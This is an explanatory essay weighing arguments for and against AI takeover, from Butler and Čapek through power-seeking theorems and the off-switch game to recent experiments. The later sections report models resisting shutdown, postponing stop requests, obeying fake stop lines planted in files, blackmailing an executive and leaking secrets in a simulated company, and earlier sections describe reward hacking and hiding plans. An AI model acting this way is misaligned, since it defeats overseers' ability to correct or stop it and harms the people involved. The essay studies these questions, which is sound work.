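# Would robots or AI take over? The arguments for and against

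## The idea of a machine takeover and the case against it

An AI takeover is a lasting loss of human power over the future to AI systems. It could happen suddenly or slowly, with or without violence. Novelists and mathematicians wrote about the possibility long before anyone could build such a system, and since the 2010s philosophers, computer scientists and the heads of AI companies have debated it as a practical matter. Skeptics usually argue that machines have no urge to dominate, that they develop gradually, and that time and energy limit how fast they can improve. The strength of these objections depends on which part of the takeover argument they address and on the kind of machine in question.

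### How present-day AI systems work

Most of the leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models. At the core of each is a neural network, a huge set of adjustable numbers that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of writing. The network predicts each next word or fragment, and an automatic procedure compares the prediction with the real text and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of these corrections, the network can handle grammar, facts, computer code and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. Next, people or other models rate its answers, and the procedure shifts the numbers towards answers that score well. Developers also use a form of reinforcement learning in which they set the network tasks with checkable results, such as writing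 a program that must pass certain tests, let it make many attempts, and strengthen whatever led to success.

The developers never write down the rules for how the finished system will behave. They choose the examples and rewards, then test the resulting system.

On its own, such a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and run it in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model a task and a list of available commands. The model writes a command, such as one to open a web page, run a program or send a message. The software executes the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the software reaches a set limit. An agent in this sense needs neither a body nor feelings. The good or harm it can do depends heavily on its access to passwords,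 money and other computers.

A robot, by contrast, is a machine with sensors and motors that acts on the physical world. Many factory robots repeat fixed movements and contain nothing like a language model. Companies are now combining the two technologies. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's AI model Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96% success rate. Films have made robot aggression the standard picture of the danger, meaning that a robot itself sets out to do harm, rather than causing it by accident or on a person's orders. A takeover would not have to begin that way. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that the most damaging people in history were not the physically strongest, and that they gained power by winning others over with words.

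As of late November 2026, the leading AI agents can do much of a skilled person's work at a computer, though their ability is uneven. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, according to the company's own figures, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) collects. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of 206 professional tasks but still judged it bad at software engineering.

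### From hostile robots to indifferent machines

In the oldest well-known version of the idea, the machines are not hostile. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, wrote a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that evolves much as animals do, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. He argued that people were making their own successors, which would feel no jealousy, avarice or ambition. The machines would become supreme because more and more people would spend their lives tending them, and they would keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs, probably in comfort. Butler saw one check on the process, which was that machines could not reproduce without human help, but he thought people might remove even that because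 it would be in their interest. He proposed destroying every machine, and added that if this now seemed impossible, the servitude had already begun.

The letter is partly satire, and two years later Butler argued nearly the opposite in the same newspaper, that machines extend the human body and improve the species. Still, the way the letter describes machines taking over deserves attention. People come to depend on machines because each step is convenient, and this requires neither malice nor a sudden leap in intelligence.

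Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota* (forced labour), in a story about artificial workers who rise up and set out to kill all mankind. One of them, Radius, says, "I want to be master over people." Čapek traces this wish to Dr Gall, a scientist at the factory who secretly made a few hundred robots more human. Helena, the director's wife, had urged him to do it because she hoped that robots more like people would not hate them. The uprising also had more ordinary causes: governments armed the robots and wanted more of them for their armies, shareholders rejected any limit, and nobody had the courage to propose a halt. The managers thought they had leverage because the robots could not make more of themselves without a secret manuscript, but Helena had just burned it.

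Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, also expected machines to take control, but he did not attribute this to hatred or any other motive. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) proposed that a machine might learn from a schoolmaster who pressed one key for pleasure and another for pain, much as in reinforcement learning. Such machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, so they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people would have to expect them to take control. Turing referred the reader to *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler had developed his idea of a machine takeover.

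Turing was more guarded in his BBC radio talk *Can digital computers think?* on 15 May 1951. He allowed that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought the species would still feel humbled. He also addressed the objection that a computer only does what its programmer orders. He agreed, but said that one can give an order without knowing what it will lead to, just as one can plant a seed without understanding how it germinates. The comparison fits trained systems better than the hand-written programs of his day.

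Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, predicted a machine takeover in his book *March of the Machines* (1997). *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997), an article published the day after the book, summarised his argument: people dominate the earth through intelligence, machines will become more intelligent than people, and so people should prepare for life under the control of machines. Superior intelligence may give a machine the ability to dominate, but this argument does not explain why it would use that ability. In the book, Warwick partly explained this by a kind of selection, in which machines that alter themselves towards a "will to survive" prove the hardest to switch off.

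Warwick's better argument, and a correct one, was that an off switch is of little use when pressing it would do too much harm. He argued that a country at war would be open to attack if it shut down its automated defences, and that the internet was already too large, and people too dependent on it, for anyone to turn it off. His forecasting was weaker. According to the cover of his book, robots would have the brain power of cats within five years.

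Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described a motive for a takeover by a superintelligence that involves no ill will. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), says that in Bostrom's view the danger comes from "a powerful, wholly nonhuman agent that lacks common sense". His standard example is a machine whose only goal is to have as many paper clips as possible. Greater intelligence, more raw material and the absence of anyone able to switch it off would all help it get more paper clips. These are instrumental goals, which are sought because they help to reach another goal. People suffer in the example because they use resources and might interfere.

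Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, added that an AI not yet strong enough to win might hide its plan until nobody could resist, which he called a "treacherous turn". His scenario also drew on the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in AI capability. If that happened, the Oxford Martin School (2014) wrote when announcing the book, the fate of people would depend on the machines as the fate of many animals now depends on people.

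Showing that robots will not come to hate people therefore rules out a threat like Čapek's Radius, but not one like Bostrom's paper-clip machine or Butler's machines, which hate nobody.

### The takeover argument in five steps

The modern argument has several versions, but most of them need something like the following chain.

1. AI becomes more capable than people, at least in the skills that matter for gaining and keeping power, such as research, planning, persuasion and breaking into computers.
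2. Its goals conflict with theirs. In the usual term the AI is misaligned, which means that it pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intend.
3. It resists correction. It might hide what it is doing, evade a shutdown, or copy itself to computers that its developers do not control.
4. It gains the means to prevail, whether these are money, hardware, weapons, human helpers, or a position in the economy that nobody else can fill.
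5. People fail to stop it in time, because they notice too late, cannot agree, or have come to depend on it.

A chain of this kind requires every step to happen. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The whole chain then has about a 33% chance. At 50% a step the result is about 3%, and at 95% it is about 77%. A sceptic therefore only needs to show that one step is very unlikely. But the calculation can also mislead in the sceptic's favour, because there may be more than one way to complete a step, and a step that looks doubtful alone may become likely once the earlier ones have happened. For example, an AI that is much more capable than people and has a goal they oppose could gain the means to prevail more easily than today's systems could.

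Not every version relies equally on all five links. Bostrom's version relies on conflicting goals and concealment. In Butler's, the machines hardly resist correction, because people cannot bear to do without them.

### Four replies and where they strike

The first reply is that machines lack an urge to dominate. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have made versions of this argument. Natural selection gave people their drives for dominance and survival, they argue, and engineers have no reason to build such drives into a machine. If so, there is less reason to expect that an AI's goals would conflict with human ones or that it would resist correction, since a machine that does not care about survival would seem to have no reason to resist being switched off. This is a strong reply to Warwick's short argument, which leaves out the machines' motive. It is an incomplete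 reply to Bostrom, because an instrumental goal can produce the same behaviour without an urge. Whether real systems form such goals is partly a question for experiment.

A different kind of reply is that AI development is gradual. This mainly challenges the last step, the failure to stop the AI in time. If each system is only a little more capable than the one before, people will see the first signs of trouble in systems too weak to do much damage, and they can correct the design before building the next. Gradual development also somewhat weakens the step about means, because an AI with a small lead would face defenders who had AI nearly as good. The reply assumes that trouble appears early and that people act on it. The first assumption would fail in a treacherous turn, and Warwick's remarks on dependence and the shareholders in Čapek's play cast doubt on the second.

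The claim that improvement takes time is different from the claim that it comes in small steps, because small steps can follow one another quickly. Suppose, again as an illustration, that AI improves through twenty rounds and that each round adds 10% to some measure of ability. The total gain is nearly sevenfold. If each round takes six months, the process lasts ten years; if each takes two weeks, it lasts forty weeks. The difference is the generation time, which is the time from an AI system to the successor it helped to build. Longer rounds delay the day when AI outstrips people and give people more time to react, so the claim bears on the first and last steps of the takeover argument, but not on what the AI's goals will be when that day comes.

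Training, running and experimenting on leading AI models also takes compute, or processing power, which requires chips, buildings and electricity. If compute is a bottleneck, meaning that a shortage of it holds back progress even when other inputs are plentiful, then better software alone cannot produce superintelligence, which weakens the first step. The need for hardware also weakens the fourth step, because an AI that wanted to run millions of copies of itself would need machines that somebody owns and can unplug. However, a limit on growth would not reduce the capability AI has already reached, and companies are building data centres for commercial reasons, whatever an AI may want.

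### Runaway improvement and takeover are different claims

Three of these four replies concern pace or supply. If they are right, they count against one scenario, in which AI does some or all of the research that produces better AI (recursive self-improvement), each round speeds up the next, and superintelligence arrives before anyone can respond. But either this scenario or a takeover could happen without the other.

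AI might improve explosively without taking over if it kept doing what people intended, though whoever directed it could gain alarming power over everyone else. Or AI might improve slowly for decades, never far exceed the best human experts, and still end up running so much of the economy, the armed forces and the state that people could no longer take back control. One form of this second outcome is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, with no seizure of power. Slow improvement gives people time to prevent this but also to grow dependent on AI.

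Of the four replies, only the one about motives does not depend on speed or supply, so it would still count if AI improved very quickly. It is weaker against gradual disempowerment, which does not require machines to want power. Butler imagined machines with no ambition that ended up in charge because people kept finding it convenient to serve them.

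## Whether a machine would be aggressive or seek power

### Aggression as a product of evolution

The best-known argument that intelligent machines need not seek power is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun published on Scientific American's blog network in 2019. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which built survival instincts into even the simplest nervous systems. Humans descend from social and often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain rank and leave offspring, so people easily confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. AI systems did not evolve this way, and Zador and LeCun conclude that people can build them to be intelligent without a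 survival instinct.

Zador and LeCun infer from other intelligent animals that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Steven Pinker also treats intelligence and motive as separate.

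The comparison with animals strengthens the objection to Warwick's argument, since it suggests that intelligence alone does not produce a desire for dominance. But Zador and LeCun go further when they write that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. This assumes that people can reliably set the goals, which is disputed. The male elephants in their example fight because winning gets them something they could not otherwise have. Dominance evolved because it was useful, but a system could also arrive at useful behaviour by planning. If it worked out that controlling a resource would help with its task, it might try to gain that control without any evolved drive to do so.

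In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) made the related point that in living things the capacity to act evolved together with the capacity to represent the world. Single cells, for example, came to detect sugar so that they could eat it. Computers had no such history, because people used them as tools and did the acting themselves. Agar's example was IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not make a plan to go there. Agar expected machines to gain this ability eventually, in small steps. Companies have since been adding it on purpose, because a system that can book the trip is worth more than one that can only name the city. The missing evolutionary history is therefore much less of a safeguard in 2026 than it was in 2011.

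### Power as a means to other goals

The main reply to the evolutionary argument is older than the article by Zador and LeCun. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that without special precautions, a robot that plays chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he compared the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

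Omohundro counted a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever its goal or design. If a robot's goal is to win as many games as possible, any action that keeps it running scores better than one that lets someone turn it off, because it can't win games while it is off. Getting more hardware and energy also scores well, because they would improve its play. Harm to people doesn't affect these scores unless the designers include it. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", but he derived them from the goal and attributed no feelings to the robot.

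One of these drives is to keep the current goal from being changed. A book-loving agent would have reason to stop an arsonist from reprogramming it to burn books, because its future actions would then defeat its present goal. This matters for the third step of the takeover argument, resistance to correction, because people who want to repair a machine's goals would also be changing them.

Omohundro also gave a reason why advanced systems would come to calculate in this way. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy, and others can make money from the inconsistency. Omohundro argued that a system able to improve itself would remove such flaws until it maximised expected utility, which means choosing the action with the highest average value, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. The argument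 is weaker than it looks because consistency restricts how preferences fit together but not what they are. For example, a machine can be consistent and still rank obeying a shutdown order above winning at chess.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a simpler example in his Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). A robot told only to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee if it is turned off. Russell stressed that this drive to survive comes from having a purpose, and is neither innate nor put in by people. This directly answers Zador and LeCun, because a machine without a survival instinct would still have a purpose.

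An article on Human Progress objects that this reasoning still relies too much on the analogy with living things, because properly designed AI systems have goals that are conditional and under outside control. The objection has some merit, since a robot told to play chess unless someone orders it to stop would violate its own goal by playing on after the order. But the robot might still score better by preventing the order, for example by hiding its mistakes. It is harder to write a goal that gives the robot nothing to gain from interfering with the order than to add such an exception.

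Ordinary chess programs do none of what Omohundro described, because they consider only positions on a board, not the possibility of being switched off. A machine has an incentive to protect itself only if it can represent that possibility, can do something about it, and staying on beyond the next few minutes would help it achieve its goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives an example where the last condition fails, a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology would delay the delivery.

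So "almost any goal" is too broad, and the argument works best for open-ended goals. An article in Skeptic argues, however, that modest goals are surprisingly hard to specify. If a machine that maximises expected utility is told to put one strawberry on a plate and then stop, it can always make success slightly more likely, perhaps by seizing the world's computers to simulate ways the strawberry might not be there. This is a real problem for a perfect maximiser, but less clearly one for a system that has learned from many examples when a job is finished.

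### A theorem about optimal behaviour

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle by proof whether the worry that machines would seek power rests on anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into other things. They used a standard model from reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. Turner and colleagues kept the states and actions fixed, varied the rewards, and asked what the optimal policies had in common, whereas researchers usually fix the rewards and look for the best policy.

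In a simple example, a machine must choose between two paths. One leads to permanent shutdown. The other leads to a junction where the machine can choose one of three permanent outcomes. If the values of all four end states are drawn at random, independently and in the same way, each is equally likely to be the best. A machine that always heads for the best end state will therefore avoid shutdown three times in four, although survival is not itself one of its values. With ninety-nine outcomes beyond the junction, it would avoid shutdown 99% of the time.

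The theorem counts rearrangements of values, so it does not depend on random draws. Any four different values, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest value on the second path. Turner and colleagues proved that if one set of options contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one, under certain conditions on the layout of the states. When a machine cares only about its average reward in the long run, most rearrangements lead it to avoid any given end state, and shutdown is usually a single end state. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, moving left into a waiting ghost ends the game, while other moves leave thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even if they look nothing like the game's own scoring.

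They also gave power a definition. Leaving out some technical detail, it is:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E(V(s) − R(s))

Power in this sense is the ability to do well whatever the goal turns out to be. In the formula, s is a state, V(s) is the most reward the machine can collect from that state onwards, and E is the average over all the reward functions under consideration. R(s), the reward for the present state, is subtracted because the machine can no longer affect it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the values in the illustration are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

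Even in the model, more power is not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues constructed a map on which moving towards the more powerful state was optimal for only one in three random reward functions, because for the others it was a detour. They also cautioned that trained systems in the real world are rarely optimal and seldom see the whole state of their surroundings. They called the idea that optimal machines would pile up resources at others' expense a conjecture, and wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

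Later work dropped the requirement that policies be optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended the result to a wide range of decision procedures, roughly those that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their settings. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained policies will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function, insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. The prediction depends heavily on that condition, which a trained network may not meet, because it may have picked up habits that only resemble pursuit of the reward.

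### Random goals and trained goals

Gallow tested the idea with a different mathematical model, in which a superintelligence called Sia has desires drawn at random. The model assumes that she is expected to like every outcome equally, that she is as likely to like each one more than expected as less, and that her desires for different outcomes are independent. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one, with no built-in preference for survival or resources.

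This result and that of Turner and colleagues can both hold, as the fork shows, though they seem to conflict. When shutdown is compared with outcome A alone, each is better half the time, and the same is true for B and for C. The tilt away from shutdown arises because A, B and C all begin with the same first step. Gallow also finds this tilt in sequences of choices, where Sia leans towards acts that leave her more choices later. He finds two other tendencies, towards acts that leave less to chance and towards keeping her present desires. (*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the last of these, arguing that an agent that drops a goal can no longer fail at it.) The tendencies can be slight. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, the one that leaves least to chance has about a 38% probability of being chosen, against 33% and 29% for the others. He concludes that the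 tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

A deeper problem is that the result depends on how outcomes are counted. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the machine might count sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If the fork's shutdown state is divided into nine states, while A, B and C stay the same, the best of the twelve is on the shutdown side nine times in twelve, which reverses the earlier three-in-four result.

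Thorstad gives defenders of the theorem two options. They can accept the result, which gives engineers an easy remedy, or they can reply that a sophisticated machine would regard all those sleepy states as much the same, which means the number of states was never a guide to its behaviour. The second reply is more plausible, but it undermines any use of the theorem as a forecast. The proof describes a structure in which survival is useful for many goals, but it doesn't give the probability that a real machine will have one of those goals.

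That probability depends on where a machine's goals come from. Thorstad points out that a machine acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. If it values shutdown at 3 and every alternative at 2 or less, it will shut itself down. That most rearrangements of those numbers would make it do otherwise matters only if its training could easily have produced one of them. Turner and colleagues conceded a similar point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, but regards as fair the concern that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing.

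An agent can also find something useful without pursuing it at any cost. A billion dollars would help Gallow with his projects, but he won't try to become a billionaire because he values the time more. Money would help Thorstad, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A takeover requires a machine that pursues power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad rightly asks for a separate argument that machines would go that far, since this is a much stronger claim than that they would find power useful. A machine that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned in the strict sense but no threat to anyone. A dangerous machine would have to give far too little weight to human control, or care so much about something else that human control hardly mattered in comparison.

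These objections defeat the claim that catastrophe is the default for a machine with unknown goals. They are weaker against the narrower worry that developers might produce a machine that pursues an open-ended goal and whose concern for people is too weak to restrain it. Some critics have told Gallow that a superintelligence would lose less by acquiring resources and so would be more willing to acquire them. He answers that what counts as a loss depends on the machine's goals. He is right, so the disagreement returns to whether people can give machines the right goals.

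### A machine with a reason to keep its off switch

In his Scientific American article, Russell proposed building machines whose sole purpose is to realise human values, but which start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them by watching human choices. Such a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone, because a person who reaches for the switch is giving it information about those values. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell turned the idea into a mathematical model called the off-switch game.

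Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person it serves and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, a person who knows whether the action is good will either allow it or switch the machine off, so the bad case is worth 0 instead of −10. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This is 4 more than acting at once, entirely because the person prevents the bad action.

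The gain shrinks as the machine becomes more confident that the action is good. At 100% confidence, the expected value is 10 either way, so the machine gains nothing from the switch. Human error also reduces the value of waiting, because the person will block some good actions and allow some bad ones. The table shows both effects, and the last column assumes a 10% error rate in both directions.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Acts at once | Waits for a person who never errs | Waits for a person who errs 10% of the time |
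|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these payoffs, a machine that is at least 50% confident does better by waiting only if the person's error rate is lower than the machine's own chance of being wrong. That limit is 40% when the machine is 60% confident and 1% when it is 99% confident.

The machines that people would most want to be able to switch off are very capable ones, which would often be more confident in their judgment than any human supervisor. Sometimes that confidence would be justified. A machine that was confident but mistaken would be more dangerous, because it would be no more likely to wait than one that was correct. Russell acknowledged that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, that they differ in their values, and that some of them are evil. A machine that learned from their choices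 would have to make allowances for all this, and the more allowances it made, the less authority it would give to a person trying to switch it off.

The off-switch game also assumes that the machine's payoff is the human's payoff. A paper-clip maximiser would learn nothing about paper clips from a person's wish to switch it off, and it would expect to lose many paper clips if the person succeeded. So the game shows that a machine can have a goal without a drive for self-preservation, which refutes the strongest reading of Omohundro, but it does not show how to give a machine the human's payoff as its goal.

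### How training could put power-seeking in

Language models do not start with a written goal and an estimate of uncertainty about it. Developers train them to predict human text, then adjust them using ratings and rewards. Both stages could introduce some power-seeking, even without natural selection acting on the models.

Predicting text is the less obvious of the two routes. Human writing is full of people who cling to life, bargain for advantage, deceive rivals and enjoy power, and it includes a century of stories in which robots do the same. To predict how such passages continue, a network has to capture how these characters behave. Although the machine never evolved, it learns from writing that carries traces of the writers' evolved motives. Zador and LeCun overlook this because they consider only the machine's own history. Still, being able to write a tyrant's speech is different from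 tending to act like a tyrant, for a network as for a novelist. The danger is that, in some unusual situation, the network might play the role of the ambitious robot while its output is controlling real tools. Human writing also contains much moral argument and many examples of restraint, so its influence on the network is mixed.

Training by reward carries a different risk, because it can reinforce any method that scores well, including ones the developers did not intend. Thorstad collects several examples from earlier research. One agent was rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly dry, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another system was meant to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's top, so it stood the red block on end and let it fall. If longer access to a computer, wider permissions or fewer interruptions regularly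 helped an agent finish its tasks, training could also strengthen a habit of getting them.

Such a habit can outlast its usefulness. In another of Thorstad's examples, an agent had learned to open chests with keys. When it was moved to an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests, as if the keys had become something like an end in themselves. The example doesn't involve power, but power is also useful for many tasks, and a system trained on enough of them might come to seek it as this one sought keys. Agar, describing Bostrom's view, gives a similar example from evolution. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because it led to offspring, but people then invented contraception, which lets them have sex without having children.

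A machine trained with rewards can learn to pursue the reward instead of what the trainer wants. The article in Skeptic describes a trainer who presses a button whenever a machine does well. A weak machine gets the most reward by cooperating, but a much stronger one might get more by taking the button from the trainer, if it had learned to pursue the button press rather than the trainer's satisfaction. It is hard to tell from good behaviour during training which of the two a machine has learned to pursue, because both lead to the same actions until it is strong enough to take the button.

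Thorstad doubts that failures like these will grow into anything catastrophic. He points out that the key-collecting agent was a very simple system, whereas a language model knows about nearly every area of human knowledge and can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models do not take instructions absurdly literally, but it shows little about their motives, because a system that understood human values without sharing them could give the same answer. Tests that give models tools, a task and a reason to expect shutdown bear more directly on motives, and in some of them models have resisted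 shutdown.

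## Whether AI systems resist control in tests and in use

### Shutdown tests and the wording of the order

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran the best-known shutdown experiment. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to solve on a computer, where they had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script to switch the model off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports resistance rates between 88% and 95% for the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4.

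The rates fell by different amounts when the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown. With that instruction in the user's message, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs, o3 in 2% and Grok 4 in 72%. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the researchers spelled out that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2% only when they gave the instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

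In July 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind followed this up with three leading models. Resistance disappeared when they explained that the models could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when they told each model that it was being shut down because a more capable system would replace it, and that it would be wiped. If the models had been trying to survive, that message should have increased resistance. More probably they were trying to finish the maths and treated the script as an obstacle.

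Still, a machine should stop when told to, however the instruction is phrased. Developers usually put their firmest rules in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that take priority over what a user types. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that when Schlatter and colleagues moved the shutdown instruction there, most models became more likely to resist.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophes from Palisade's results: the task involved no serious harm, it was one study of one task, most of the trouble came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed it. The first and last are good points. The third understates the problem, because Grok 4 stood out only after the researchers told the models to comply. Before that, o3 and GPT-5 behaved much like Grok 4.

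### Stop requests in the middle of programming work

A larger experiment from October 2026 partly addresses the complaint about a single task. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took 150 recordings of AI agents doing programming work, a third each from SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and real developers' conversations with an AI assistant. They cut each recording at ten points, inserted one of six stop requests, and asked seven current models to continue from there, which produced 63,000 responses. The requests ranged from a plain "Stop now, please" to a notice that the task had been cancelled. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from the authorised operator.

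Across all seven models, 0.8% of responses for SWE-bench, 3.6% for Terminal-Bench and 1.4% for the developers' conversations refused, postponed the shutdown or kept working. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller version without the signature check, and another in which they hid fake stop requests in the files an agent was reading. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Obeyed a fake request (out of 32) |
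|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the stop requests when it could not verify who had sent them, but none when it could. So at least some of what looks like resistance comes from being unable to verify who sent the request. Checking the sender can help prevent sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly anyone, even when the request was a line planted in a data file, which would make it easy to sabotage.

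In the developers' conversations, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid, so doubt does not explain all of them. The models often wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop at once, it replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In 18.5% of the failures in the developers' conversations, the model agreed to stop but then chose the command for postponing, which looks like a simple mistake.

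Self-preservation is not among the common reasons that Biyani and colleagues list, but they classify up to 17% of the failures as "other", and models gave no reason for about half of the failures on SWE-bench. They also caution that a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour. The test was also mild, since the worst outcome the model faced was an unfinished job.

### Blackmail in an invented company

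Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, put 16 models from several developers in charge of the email at an invented company. In the main version, the model had instructions to serve American interests. It could learn from the emails that the company was turning away from that goal, that an executive was about to replace it with a model that had the opposite goal, and that he was having an affair. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail 96 times, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 times each, DeepSeek-R1 79 times, GPT-4o 15 times, and Llama 4 Maverick never. A small addition to the prompt raised Maverick's rate to 12%.

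Anthropic then separated the threat from the conflict over goals. In one version, the model had no assigned goal and, according to the emails, its replacement had the same priorities but performed better. Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to zero and Claude Sonnet 3.7's from 65% to 1%. In another version, nobody planned to replace the model, but its goal conflicted with the company's and a supposed rival firm asked it for secret blueprints. Every model leaked them, at rates from 4% to 100%. With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model attempted blackmail and there was one leak.

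Clearer instructions helped less here than in Palisade's test. When the system prompt told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% and its leaking rate from 96% to 75%. Palisade's models may have misunderstood what the user wanted, but this seems unlikely for Opus 4, and models in the study often wrote that an action was unethical before taking it.

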